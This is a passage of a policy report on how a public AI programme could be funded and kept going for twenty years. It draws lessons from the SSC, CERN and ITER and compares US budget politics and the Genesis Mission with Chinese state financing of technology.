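Riordan concludes that the collider was too large and expensive for a single nation, however rich. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because the United States could easily have paid for it. The president's request for 1994 was $640 million, less than 0.01% of American output and under 0.05% of federal spending. As a share of output, that is less than the small AI programme would cost the United States. Riordan's political evidence is stronger. A few thousand physicists had to defend the project every year against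 rival claims on the same energy and water budget, with no foreign government to help them, and their director had to answer for overruns under oath. Riordan also thinks that a smaller machine at Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived. It would have saved about $2 billion in new buildings and staff, but it would also have closely resembled the LHC, and opponents were already asking why the United States did not join that project instead.

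### ITER, late but alive

ITER is a reactor being built in southern France to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful energy. Its seven members are the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear body), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. As host, Europe pays about 45% of construction costs and the other six pay about 9% each. Once the machine runs, Europe's share falls to 34%, the United States and Japan pay 13% each, and the other four pay 10% each.

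ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. Under the founding agreement, ITER (2006), each member sets up a domestic agency, which orders components from the member's own industry and ships them to France. This keeps the money and expertise at home, which makes the contribution easier to defend in a national parliament. However, the people assembling the reactor do not control the firms making its parts. Europe and South Korea, for instance, are both building sections of the vacuum vessel, which have to fit together to within millimetres. A late or faulty section delays the whole project, and the central organisation cannot switch to another supplier.

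The voting rules add to the delay. All seven ITER members must agree on the director-general, the total budget, any change in how they share costs, and any loan. They decide most other questions by a vote weighted by contribution if they cannot reach consensus. CERN's Council could arrange a loan and discipline its managers within months of discovering an overrun, but ITER's members need unanimity for the equivalent decisions, and some of them have very poor relations with each other.

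In 2010 EU governments approved about €6.6 billion, in 2008 prices, for Europe's share of building the ITER nuclear fusion project. Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* reports that the estimate later rose to €12 billion in the same prices. By October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, according to Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. Costs have clearly risen a great deal, but the last figure does not show that they quadrupled, because it probably includes inflation and later phases.

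ITER's schedule has slipped even more visibly. Under the 2016 plan, the reactor would have produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2025. ITER now expects to begin research in 2034 and to use real fusion fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, in 2039, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the end of the project has moved from 2042 to 2059. The ITER agreement took effect in 2007 for 35 years, and its *Article 24* allows extensions of no more than ten years. Unless the members amend it, the agreement will expire by 2052 even if fully extended, seven years before the project is due to end.

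Progress has improved recently. In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of the vessel's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

ITER has survived delays far longer than the SSC's mainly because leaving is expensive and awkward. A member may withdraw after ten years, but it still owes its share of construction, and the host may not withdraw at all. If a member stopped delivering its parts, the other six would be left with an incomplete machine. The same ties make a partner hard to remove. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology there. CERN, where Russia was never a member, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in 2024.

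### Conditions for survival

Binding multi-year funding worked mostly by changing what happens when a parliament does nothing. A CERN member still owes its contribution if it takes no decision, whereas an American project gets no new money until Congress acts. A government that wants to leave CERN must also announce it, explain it to two dozen allies and wait, while opponents of the Superconducting Super Collider could end the project by winning once in Congress.

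An international agreement does not guarantee national funding, though. The United States left ITER at the design stage in the late 1990s, after Congress stopped funding it, and rejoined in 2003. Soon after the ITER agreement took effect, Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 to almost nothing. The United States later made up the shortfall, but its partners had learned that American contributions still depend on the yearly appropriation.

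Spreading contracts widely helps keep a project funded, within limits. Congress cancelled the SSC in the same year that it narrowly spared the International Space Station, which had many of the same problems but, as AIP pointed out, far more jobs in far more places. CERN uses a formula to spread its contracts. *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget and classes a result below 1 as "poorly balanced", which gives that country's firms some preference in bidding. Germany, the largest contributor, is currently below 1 but shows no sign of leaving. Apollo had more jobs in more districts than any of these projects, which kept the space centres open, but the Moon landings still ended. A government that spreads the work around can expect an institution to last, though perhaps with much less money than it was promised.

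A project's cost matters more as a share of the budget that funds it than as a share of the economy. The SSC's cost was trivial for the United States but enormous for American physics, and some of its most effective critics were physicists in other fields who feared for their own grants. CERN has the same problem, but its Council deals with it in private. On CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would owe about $1 billion a year for the small AI programme, $2.5 billion for the middle one and $20 billion for the large one. A research ministry might manage the contribution to the small programme, but the large one would need a decision by the whole government, and every later government would reconsider it.

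Foreign partners protect a project if they have already contributed to it and cancelling it would visibly wrong them. By the time the Large Hadron Collider ran over budget, more than twenty countries had committed money or equipment. The Superconducting Super Collider had $15 million from abroad, so Congress could cancel it without breaking a promise to any major partner. Congress had begun demanding foreign money in 1990, when the design, site and leadership were already American and partners could expect little in return for paying. To gain this protection, a programme has to share control with its partners at the start, before it needs their help.

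The projects also differed in who paid for cost overruns. All three big machines ran over budget. CERN covered its overrun by taking money from other experiments and from future years' budgets, and Europe paid most of ITER's. The SSC needed more money from Congress, and the request came at a very bad time. A public AI programme will almost certainly run over budget too, and a reserve or a right to borrow would let it cover the overrun without going back to a parliament that may be hostile.

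### Where AI differs from a collider

CERN's equipment lasts for decades. CERN still uses an accelerator from 1959 to feed protons into the LHC, which sits in a tunnel dug for its predecessor and should run into the 2040s. This gave CERN a long, cheap period after construction in which to pay off its debts. An AI laboratory would have no such period, because its chips last only four or five years. If it borrowed to buy its first chips and repaid the loan over ten years, it would still be paying for them when it bought its third set. It could use loans to spread the cost of each set over the years that set is in use.

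Delay is also worse for AI than for particle physics. The LHC started about three years late and still discovered the Higgs boson, the particle it was built to find. The largest AI sites are growing so fast that a cluster finished two years late would be far behind them when it opened. CERN's usual remedy of finishing the same machine more slowly would ruin a frontier laboratory, though it would do little harm to a computing service for scientists.

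Contracts for a European AI programme would also be harder to spread among countries. ITER's members accepted a clumsy way of building a reactor because it gave their own industries work. But most of what the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would spend before training a model would go on chips and the connections between them, which Europe does not make. The programme could distribute buildings, power contracts and research posts to win over sceptical governments, but these account for only about a quarter of the initial spending.

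Data centres can be built in stages, so an AI programme could open within two or three years and have something to show before the next election, which the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) never did. It could also survive a cut that would end an accelerator project, because a few data centres are still useful while a partly built collider produces no physics. But a government could also abandon an AI programme more easily. The SSC's unfinished tunnel in Texas would be hard to sell, whereas many companies would rent or buy a public laboratory's chips, so a finance minister who closed the laboratory could recover part of the cost.

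The largest difference between these projects and a public AI laboratory is competition. In 2001 the CERN physicist Friedrich Dydak said in Physics Today that the LHC was the highest-energy accelerator in the world and so had no competition. Physicists who wanted to work at that energy had to go there, and no company was offering to double their pay. A public AI laboratory would have to keep its staff from leaving for some of the richest employers in the world. In every budget, it would also have to justify building something that others already have and will sell access to. A similar question hurt the SSC once the LHC was proposed. A safety institute or a service for university scientists can justify itself because companies do not supply enough of what it does. A laboratory that trains frontier models would need a justification that still convinced people after its rivals had released something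 better.

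## The United States: money, politics and a national programme

The United States could pay for a public AI programme in any of the three sizes, and its companies design the chips it would need. Keeping the programme going for twenty years would be much harder, because Congress approves research funding one year at a time and rarely finishes on schedule.

### Federal finances and the three sizes

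In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The deficit was the largest in five years. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) estimates the deficit at 6.2% of national output and debt held by the public (what the government owes outside lenders) at $32.3 trillion, or 100% of output. This debt was a larger share of output only in 1945 and 1946.

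Interest cost the government $1.14 trillion in the year, according to *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026), which uses figures from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan budget analysts. That is about $3.1 billion a day. A year of the small programme would cost less than two days of interest, and a year of the large one as much as a month of interest.

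Most federal spending, including pensions, health insurance and interest, goes out under permanent law and needs no yearly vote. Research depends on discretionary spending, which Congress decides each year. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) put this at $1.88 trillion for 2026, with $885 billion for defence and $996 billion for everything else. Individual civilian science agencies have much smaller budgets. Senate appropriators propose $24.9 billion for NASA in 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, gets roughly $9 billion a year. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for large physics facilities and supercomputers, had $8.2 billion in 2026.

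| Compared with | Yearly amount | Small ($5bn a year) | Middle ($12bn a year) | Large ($100bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal spending | $7.40 trillion | 0.07% | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| Discretionary spending | $1.88 trillion | 0.27% | 0.64% | 5.3% |
| Discretionary spending outside defence | $996 billion | 0.5% | 1.2% | 10% |
| NASA | $24.9 billion | 20% | 48% | 400% |
| National Science Foundation | about $9 billion | 56% | 130% | 1,100% |
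| Department of Energy's Office of Science | $8.2 billion | 61% | 146% | 1,200% |

Even the large programme looks manageable next to total federal spending, but it would cost more than twice as much as the three science agencies combined. The small one would be negligible to the Treasury but equal to three-fifths of the Office of Science's budget. The administration already wants to cut that budget by $1.1 billion in 2027 while making AI a primary focus, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

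The part of the budget that funds science is also shrinking in real terms. CBO projects that discretionary spending outside defence will reach $1,144 billion in 2036, 15% more than in 2026, which is less than expected inflation. Over the same decade, it expects yearly interest payments to double to $2.1 trillion and debt to reach 120% of output. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget now considers even those projections optimistic, because interest rates have risen and the Supreme Court has struck down many of the tariffs that CBO was counting on. Further out, CBO projects debt of 175% of output, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office’s February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026). According to the American Action Forum, interest would overtake Social Security, the public pension system, as the largest federal expense by 2048,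 about when a twenty-year programme starting now would end.

The United States could still afford the programme. If the government borrowed the whole cost of the large programme at 4.3%, roughly the rate CBO expects on ten-year bonds, it would owe about $3.1 trillion more after twenty years. It borrowed nearly two-thirds of that amount in 2026 alone. But deficits that large make every new programme a target for members of Congress who want to show they can cut something, as the Superconducting Super Collider was in 1993.

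### One budget at a time

Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriation bills before each fiscal year starts on 1 October. It last finished them all on time in 1996. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies at about the previous year's level and normally forbids them to start new projects. Without one, the unfunded agencies have to shut down, as many did in the autumn of 2025.

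The 2027 budget is a typical case. Smith (2026) reported on 1 September, in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, that the House had passed a stopgap lasting until 11 December. On 8 December House appropriators proposed another, lasting until 19 March (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). Only two of the twelve appropriations bills would get full-year funding, one for Congress itself and one for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). The Department of Energy would then spend almost half of the fiscal year on its 2026 budget. An accelerator laboratory could cope with this, but an AI laboratory that had planned to order chips in October would have to wait until spring. At the recent pace, the world's largest AI site would nearly double in capacity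 in the meantime.

A twenty-year programme needs twenty of these budgets in a row. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. It would need a chance of nearly 97% every year to have an even chance of lasting that long. The years are not really independent, because a programme that survives its first few budgets gains employees, contractors and local politicians who defend it. Still, small annual risks accumulate, so even a programme with comfortable majorities can have poor long-term prospects.

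The executive branch can also take money away after Congress has voted it. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* accuses the administration of trying to shrink, delay and redirect funding for civilian research. The foundation is a campaign group, but members of Congress have similar worries. House appropriators told the Department of Energy to keep its main AI programme within the purposes they had funded, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who runs that programme, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

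### Ways to commit money for longer

A Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law, but it can make cancelling a programme require more votes, more time or more money.

The simplest way is for Congress to appropriate several years' money at once, as the infrastructure law of 2021 did for five years. Congress has since moved some of that law's energy money to other uses, and part of it raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.4 billion in 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A future Congress looking for savings could take money from an AI fund in the same way, especially while the fund held billions that the laboratory had not yet spent.

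Congress can also provide money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The 2025 reconciliation law gave a combined $5.4 billion to the oil reserve, energy lending, nuclear weapons work and the Office of Science, on top of their yearly budgets, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief*. That amount would cover about one year of the small programme. Reconciliation works best when one party controls the presidency and both houses, but the other party then has the least reason to protect the funding.

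Long contracts give less protection against budget changes than they seem to. Under a rule in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department can sign a multi-year contract only if it either funds the whole period at the start or makes the government's obligation depend on future budgets. A supplier who accepts the second kind of contract takes on the political risk and will probably charge more for it.

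Military procurement comes closer to what an AI laboratory needs. Congress sometimes lets the Pentagon buy ships and aircraft under contracts of up to five years, which is about the working life of a generation of AI chips. If a later Congress cancels the contract, the government compensates the builder. The middle programme would take only 1.4% of the defence budget, so it would be less conspicuous there than in a science agency. However, a laboratory inside the Pentagon would find it hard to employ foreign researchers, publish its methods or convince allies that it was a civilian project.

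The strongest domestic protection would be a permanent law that gives the programme a fixed sum every year, perhaps from a tax on AI chips or data centres. Fuel taxes pay for American motorways in a broadly similar way. As with a member's contribution to CERN, the funding would continue if the legislature did nothing, and an opponent would have to get a repeal through both houses and past the president. But Congress dislikes giving up its yearly control and has rarely done so for research. A realistic law might permanently guarantee money for salaries and electricity, and fund each new set of chips in a single five-year appropriation.

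### What Washington has started

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. This was its top recommendation, but it did not say how much the programme would cost. The commission also recognised the problem with yearly budgets and wanted multi-year contracting authority for work with the leading AI and cloud companies.

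President Trump's order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project too, but it is not trying to build artificial general intelligence. The Department of Energy leads it and is building a shared platform for researchers. A consortium connects the department's 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, according to the University of Washington. The mission's purpose is close to that of the European plans for shared scientific computing.

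In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis from over 15 agencies. The total includes research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), so it is not equivalent to a year's funding for the small programme, though the amounts are similar. Much of it was probably in the agencies' budgets already. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to their models, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

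The projects are small. Genesis supported 297 of them in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). The latest round included twelve larger second-phase awards, which share $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). These average about $13 million each, which is generous for a research grant but would buy no more than a few hundred advanced chips.

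The White House requested $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for the department's AI and quantum office, but Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's draft would cap Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million, less than a tenth of the small programme's yearly cost. Gil said "we are limited by funding" and called Genesis a decade-long endeavour that cannot succeed at the intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. After one year, Genesis has a presidential order, a director and some 70 partner organisations, but no multi-year funding.

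An older scheme, the National AI Research Resource, has had similar trouble. It is meant to give university researchers the computing power that companies have. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. The NSF started a pilot a year later with computing time contributed by agencies and companies, but bills to make the resource permanent stalled in the 118th Congress. Even at its full planned size, the resource would have been much smaller than the small programme.

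### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, is the most detailed public analysis of what a real Manhattan Project for AI would look like. Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, bring private computing together under it, and spend as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. Those shares were 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, equal to $122 billion a year in 2025, and 0.8% for NASA, equal to $244 billion. They also assumed ample money and political support, and looked only for physical limits.

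Their first method converts the larger budget into chips over three years and runs them all for 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Here 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware, and 1.3 is the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do. The chips run at 0.4 of their rated speed, and the final 2 is for using less precise arithmetic, which doubles that speed. The result would be half as large with the Manhattan Project's budget. The large programme, at $100 billion a year, would reach about 5 × 10^28.

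The second method starts from the chips that American companies were going to own anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the country at $99 billion and expected companies to buy about $230 billion more each year. Together, these would equal 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They calculated that these chips could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, or nearer 1.9 × 10^29 at the speed and precision used in the first method. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the number of operations used to train GPT-4. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years earlier than the existing trend would.

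In the first method, the government buys chips with public money, while in the second it gathers chips that companies have already bought and would have to find a way to pay the owners. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as before, which would bring progress forward by about a year.

They put the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the president could give the government's orders priority under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate looks low. The GB200 systems in the Centre for Future Generations' plan need about 0.67 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so 27 million H100 equivalents would draw 18 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, but a total above ten gigawatts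 seems more likely than 7.4.

Berg and Ho neither recommended nor predicted a national project. They noted that one might come about in a war, for example over Taiwan, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to be able to supply all the chips. A sudden government order could also drive up prices. Laboratories also have to work up to a huge training run through a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time however many chips are available.

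Berg and Ho's target date is about a year away and no such project exists, so nobody will test their estimate as they framed it. Their view that the American economy could absorb spending on this scale has held up well. By early 2026 private investment in American data centres had reached 1.4% of output, well above Apollo's peak. Epoch AI calculates such figures by adding data-centre construction, networking equipment and spending on computers above its earlier trend, so they include some data centres that do no AI work. OpenAI alone expects to pass ten gigawatts in 2027, but across many sites rather than the single site Berg and Ho examined, which is harder.

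The enormous training run that Berg and Ho projected has not happened. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a two-thousandth of the projected amount. Companies have found better uses for their chips, such as running experiments and serving paying customers. A government that pooled the country's chips for one giant run would be betting on a method that the leading laboratories have so far not chosen, even though they have plenty of computing power.

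Chips and power are a minor obstacle for the smaller programmes. The middle one needs about 1.1 gigawatts, an eighth of the new gas capacity planned for 2027. It would have to compete with American companies for chips in a tight market, but it would not need an export licence from another government. Like every other buyer of advanced chips, it depends on factories in Taiwan. The large programme, at nine gigawatts or more, would need as much power as all the new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply.

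### Laboratories, an agency or pooled computing

A national programme could use the laboratory system that the Manhattan Project left behind. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) traces the department's origins to that project. Nearly all of the department's laboratories still work as the wartime ones did. The government owns the site and equipment and sets the mission, while a university, company or non-profit group runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff. Because the staff are not civil servants, the contractor can pay them more than government scales allow, though still far less than an AI company offers.

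The Department of Energy's laboratories already have supercomputers, guarded sites, staff with security clearances and supporters in Congress. A new AI centre at one of them could therefore open sooner than a new institution. But it would depend on the same annual energy appropriations bill as the rest of the department's work, and its director would compete for money with fusion, particle physics and repairs to old buildings. The department would also have to approve its purchases, in a market where companies sign deals worth billions within weeks.

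A new agency would have its own budget line and a head who answers to the president. Congress could write special rules for its pay, procurement and multi-year funds, which is easier for a new body than for an old one. The precedent is NASA, which opened in 1958 by absorbing an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff. An AI agency would need to take over people and computers from the energy laboratories, and the committees that oversee those laboratories would resist. Its separate budget would also be an easy target for cuts.

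Pooling private computing is the only approach that could reach the frontier quickly, because companies own most of the chips. In the voluntary version, companies lend the government computing time, as they do for Genesis. This is cheap, but companies can take the chips back when their customers want them. In the compulsory version, the government would use emergency powers to put its own work first and would pay for what it used. The Defense Production Act lets the government go to the front of the queue, but Congress has to renew most of the act every few years. The government would also still need to persuade researchers to work for a project that had just taken priority on their employer's computers.

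The energy laboratories are the sensible choice for the small and middle programmes, ideally with a separate budget line and five-year funding for chips. A new agency is worth the delay only if the programme will build frontier models for decades. Compulsory pooling makes sense only in a war or after a serious AI accident. It could be large and fast, like the original Manhattan Project, but it would be a poor basis for twenty years of research, because companies would stop buying chips if they expected the government to take control of those chips.

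### What the 2026 election changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, while President Trump stays in office until January 2029. If Congress passes the proposed stopgap, the new majority will settle the Department of Energy's 2027 budget in March.

This is probably good news for science in general. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that even the Republican Senate had proposed modest increases for the NSF and NASA's science, unlike the House. FASEB reports that House Democrats had objected to an energy bill that raised its defence portion by 2% and cut the rest by 6%. The outlook for Genesis is less clear. Gil says he has been briefing both parties in both chambers. But Genesis began with an order from a president whom the new majority opposes, and Democrats who restore money to the NSF may prefer to take it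 from a programme associated with him.

Divided government also makes long commitments harder to pass. The president would have to sign any permanent funding law, and reconciliation helps little when he and the congressional majority disagree. But a law that both a Democratic Congress and a Republican president accepted would start with supporters in both parties, which the reconciliation law of 2025 did not. A programme that began in 2027 would go through five presidential and ten congressional elections in twenty years, so its supporters should care more about getting votes from both parties at the start than about which party controls Congress in the first year.

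### If companies already spend more

The strongest argument against an American programme is that the country already has what the programme would build. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about a hundred times what the Senate proposes for Genesis in 2027. Even the large programme would spend less than a quarter of what private investors are putting into American data centres each year. The federal government also cannot argue, as European governments can, that it would depend on foreign companies without a public laboratory. The leading companies are under American law, and the government can buy their services, inspect them or regulate them for much less than building a rival would cost.

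This is a good argument against a public laboratory that would sell or give away the same kind of models, but it has little force against independent testing, safety research and computing for university scientists. A company has reasons to play down faults in its own models, and less reason to pay for safety research that also helps its competitors. The small programme could fund all three on a larger scale than universities have ever had.

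Private investors have not committed to twenty years of spending either. Some of the largest are close to spending more than their operations bring in, and shareholders can change direction faster than Congress can. If the boom ended, a public programme could buy chips cheaply and hire researchers who had just lost their jobs. It would need its funding in place beforehand, because Congress would be unlikely to start a large AI programme just after investors had lost heavily on the technology.

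## China: state funds, planning and chips

China could afford a public AI programme, and its political system could probably keep one going longer than the American system could. Getting enough chips would be harder, because the United States restricts which processors China can buy and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good ones.

### Public finances and the three sizes

Much of China's public debt is outside the official budget. Local governments own thousands of companies, called local government financing vehicles, which borrow to build roads, metro lines and industrial parks. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its latest yearly review of the economy, therefore gives two sets of figures. One set covers the ordinary budgets of central and local government, including social security. The other, called "augmented", also includes the financing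 vehicles and certain state investment funds.

The IMF estimates that Chinese governments took in 25.0% of national output in 2025 and spent 33.7%, leaving a deficit of 8.7%. On the IMF's broader "augmented" measure, the deficit was 14.3%. Debt was 68.4% of output on the narrower measure and 126.6% on the augmented one. The IMF expects augmented debt to reach about 154% of output by 2030.

The Chinese government rejects the augmented measure. By its own count, its debt totalled 102.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, or about 73% of output, according to the state-run Global Times' *Here is why China’s debt level won’t limit macro policy space* (2026). Another IMF series puts debt at 107% of output for 2026. Continuum Economics explains that this series is wider than the official count but leaves out some of the financing vehicles' debt.

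China's central government has debt equal to 29% of GDP, compared with 100% for the American federal government. Provinces and cities bear most of the financial strain, so a new national programme would need central money.

China already spends heavily on favoured industries. The IMF puts the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land at about 4% of output. The table compares the three programme sizes with these amounts, using the IMF's figure of $19.5 trillion for output in 2025.

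| Compared with | Yearly amount | Small ($5bn a year) | Middle ($12bn a year) | Large ($100bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | $6.6 trillion | 0.08% | 0.18% | 1.5% |
| Government revenue | $4.9 trillion | 0.10% | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Government deficit | $1.7 trillion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Support for favoured industries | about $780 billion | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13% |

China could pay for the large programme by redirecting about an eighth of its industrial support. The IMF wants China to cut much of that support anyway, because it estimates that these policies have diverted money and workers to less productive uses, lowering Chinese output by about 2%.

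Borrowing is also cheap. Ten-year government bonds paid 1.8% in 2025, and at that rate the large programme would add about $2.4 trillion to the debt over twenty years, compared with $3.1 trillion in the United States. Falling prices reduce this advantage because they make debt harder to repay, and prices across the Chinese economy fell by 1% in 2025. The IMF thinks China will eventually have to improve its underlying budget balance by about 7% of output to stop its debt from growing. A programme costing half a percent of output would make that slightly harder.

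### How the state pays for technology

The government sets its priorities in five-year plans, and ministries, provinces and state banks then fund them. The current plan runs from 2026 to 2030. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* quotes Goldman Sachs as saying that policymakers intend to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks over those five years. That is about $60 billion a year, five times the cost of the middle programme, but the figure includes data centres of every kind, and some of the money may come from state-owned companies.

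The closest precedent for a long technology programme is the national chip fund, which buys stakes in semiconductor companies. The government set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third round in 2024. The three rounds total roughly $100 billion, as much as the small programme would cost over twenty years. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third round, and six big state banks provided about a third of that round's capital.

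A newer fund comes closer to binding multi-year funding. In December 2025 the government launched a national venture capital fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central money, and it hopes other investors will bring the total to 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). The finance ministry raised the central money by issuing very long-term bonds, The Edge Singapore reports. The fund is to run for twenty years, investing for the first ten and selling its stakes over the last ten, according to Zhitongcaijing (2025). Three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong, each have more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025).

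This fund could not pay for a large laboratory under its present rules. At least 70% of its money must go to seed or early-stage companies, according to GMT8 Press' *guide funds to invest in seed stage and early stage enterprises* (2025). The fund also expects to sell its investments, and a public laboratory would have no shares to sell. But it shows that the finance ministry will commit borrowed money to technology for two decades when the leadership asks, a commitment the US Congress has not made for AI.

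Local governments also have investment funds. The IMF estimates that these and a related type of construction fund added spending worth 0.5% of output in 2025, or nearly $100 billion, which is about what the large programme would cost. The funds are unlikely to grow much, because net income from land sales, once an important source of local money, fell from 2.4% of output in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025. Local governments' financing vehicles also have to find new income as official support recedes and refinancing gets harder, according to *China's LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup* (Cheng, 2026).

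State banks are the other main source of funding. They lend at low interest rates to sectors that the plan favours, and Chinese AI companies rely more on bank loans than their American rivals do. Loans suit data centres that can repay them by charging for their services, but are poorly suited to research laboratories, which would need government grants to repay them.

### State money and company money

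During 2025, Bank of America forecast that Chinese AI investment that year would total 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion), with the government providing up to 400 billion yuan, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The widely repeated figure of nearly $100 billion is the top of that range. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, published by China Banking News, reports that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the technology giants and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in the same year.

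These two forecasts conflict, because 400 billion yuan from the government and 490 billion from the companies add up to more than Bank of America's total. The most likely explanation is that the state controls the telecoms operators, so an analyst can count their spending as either public or corporate. If Bank of America's total and the Renmin figure are both about right, the government's direct spending was between 110 and 210 billion yuan, or $15–30 billion. This rough estimate suggests that the Chinese state may already spend more on AI each year than the middle programme would cost.

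In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the research firm Rhodium Group expects the 13 companies it studied, including Huawei and the three telecoms operators, to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about twice as much as in 2025 but only 15–20% of the American level. Goldman Sachs cautions that company spending understates China's capacity, because data centres cost much less to build there and the government leads much of the investment. By its count, China's data centres had 60% of the installed capacity of America's in mid-2025, though that includes many that do no AI work.

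Chinese companies are also running short of cash. The combined free cash flow (what remains after investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that income from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's AI investment. DeepSeek, the laboratory known for training good models cheaply, has the same difficulty. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

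The case for a public frontier laboratory is therefore stronger in China than in the United States. The large programme would add nearly three-quarters to what Rhodium's 13 companies invest in a year. Even the middle programme would give one laboratory more money than most Chinese AI developers can raise. But Rhodium expects state investment to keep favouring chips over frontier laboratories. That is sensible while chips are scarce, because extra money for a laboratory would mostly bid up chip prices.

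### Four plans in twenty years

China has kept some technology programmes going for longer than any American president can stay in office. It approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a space station as the final stage, and completed the station in 2022. Since 2017 the government has had a plan to lead the world in AI, as Recorded Future notes, and has supported the industry. The national legislature votes on the budget every March and has never rejected one.

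A twenty-year Chinese programme starting in 2027 would face four new five-year plans. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have an 81% chance of lasting the full term. An American programme with the same odds at each of twenty annual budgets would have a 36% chance. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because its leaders can also drop a programme between plans without outside approval.

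Getting a project into a five-year plan is not easy. Chinese physicists have designed a 100-kilometre collider, a project very similar to CERN. It would cost about 36 billion yuan, less than half as much as Europe's next collider, but the government left it out of the 2026–2030 plan. The physicists expect to try again for the next one. An AI programme has a much better chance because of its potential economic and military advantages, but if the leadership lost interest, its supporters might also have to wait five years.

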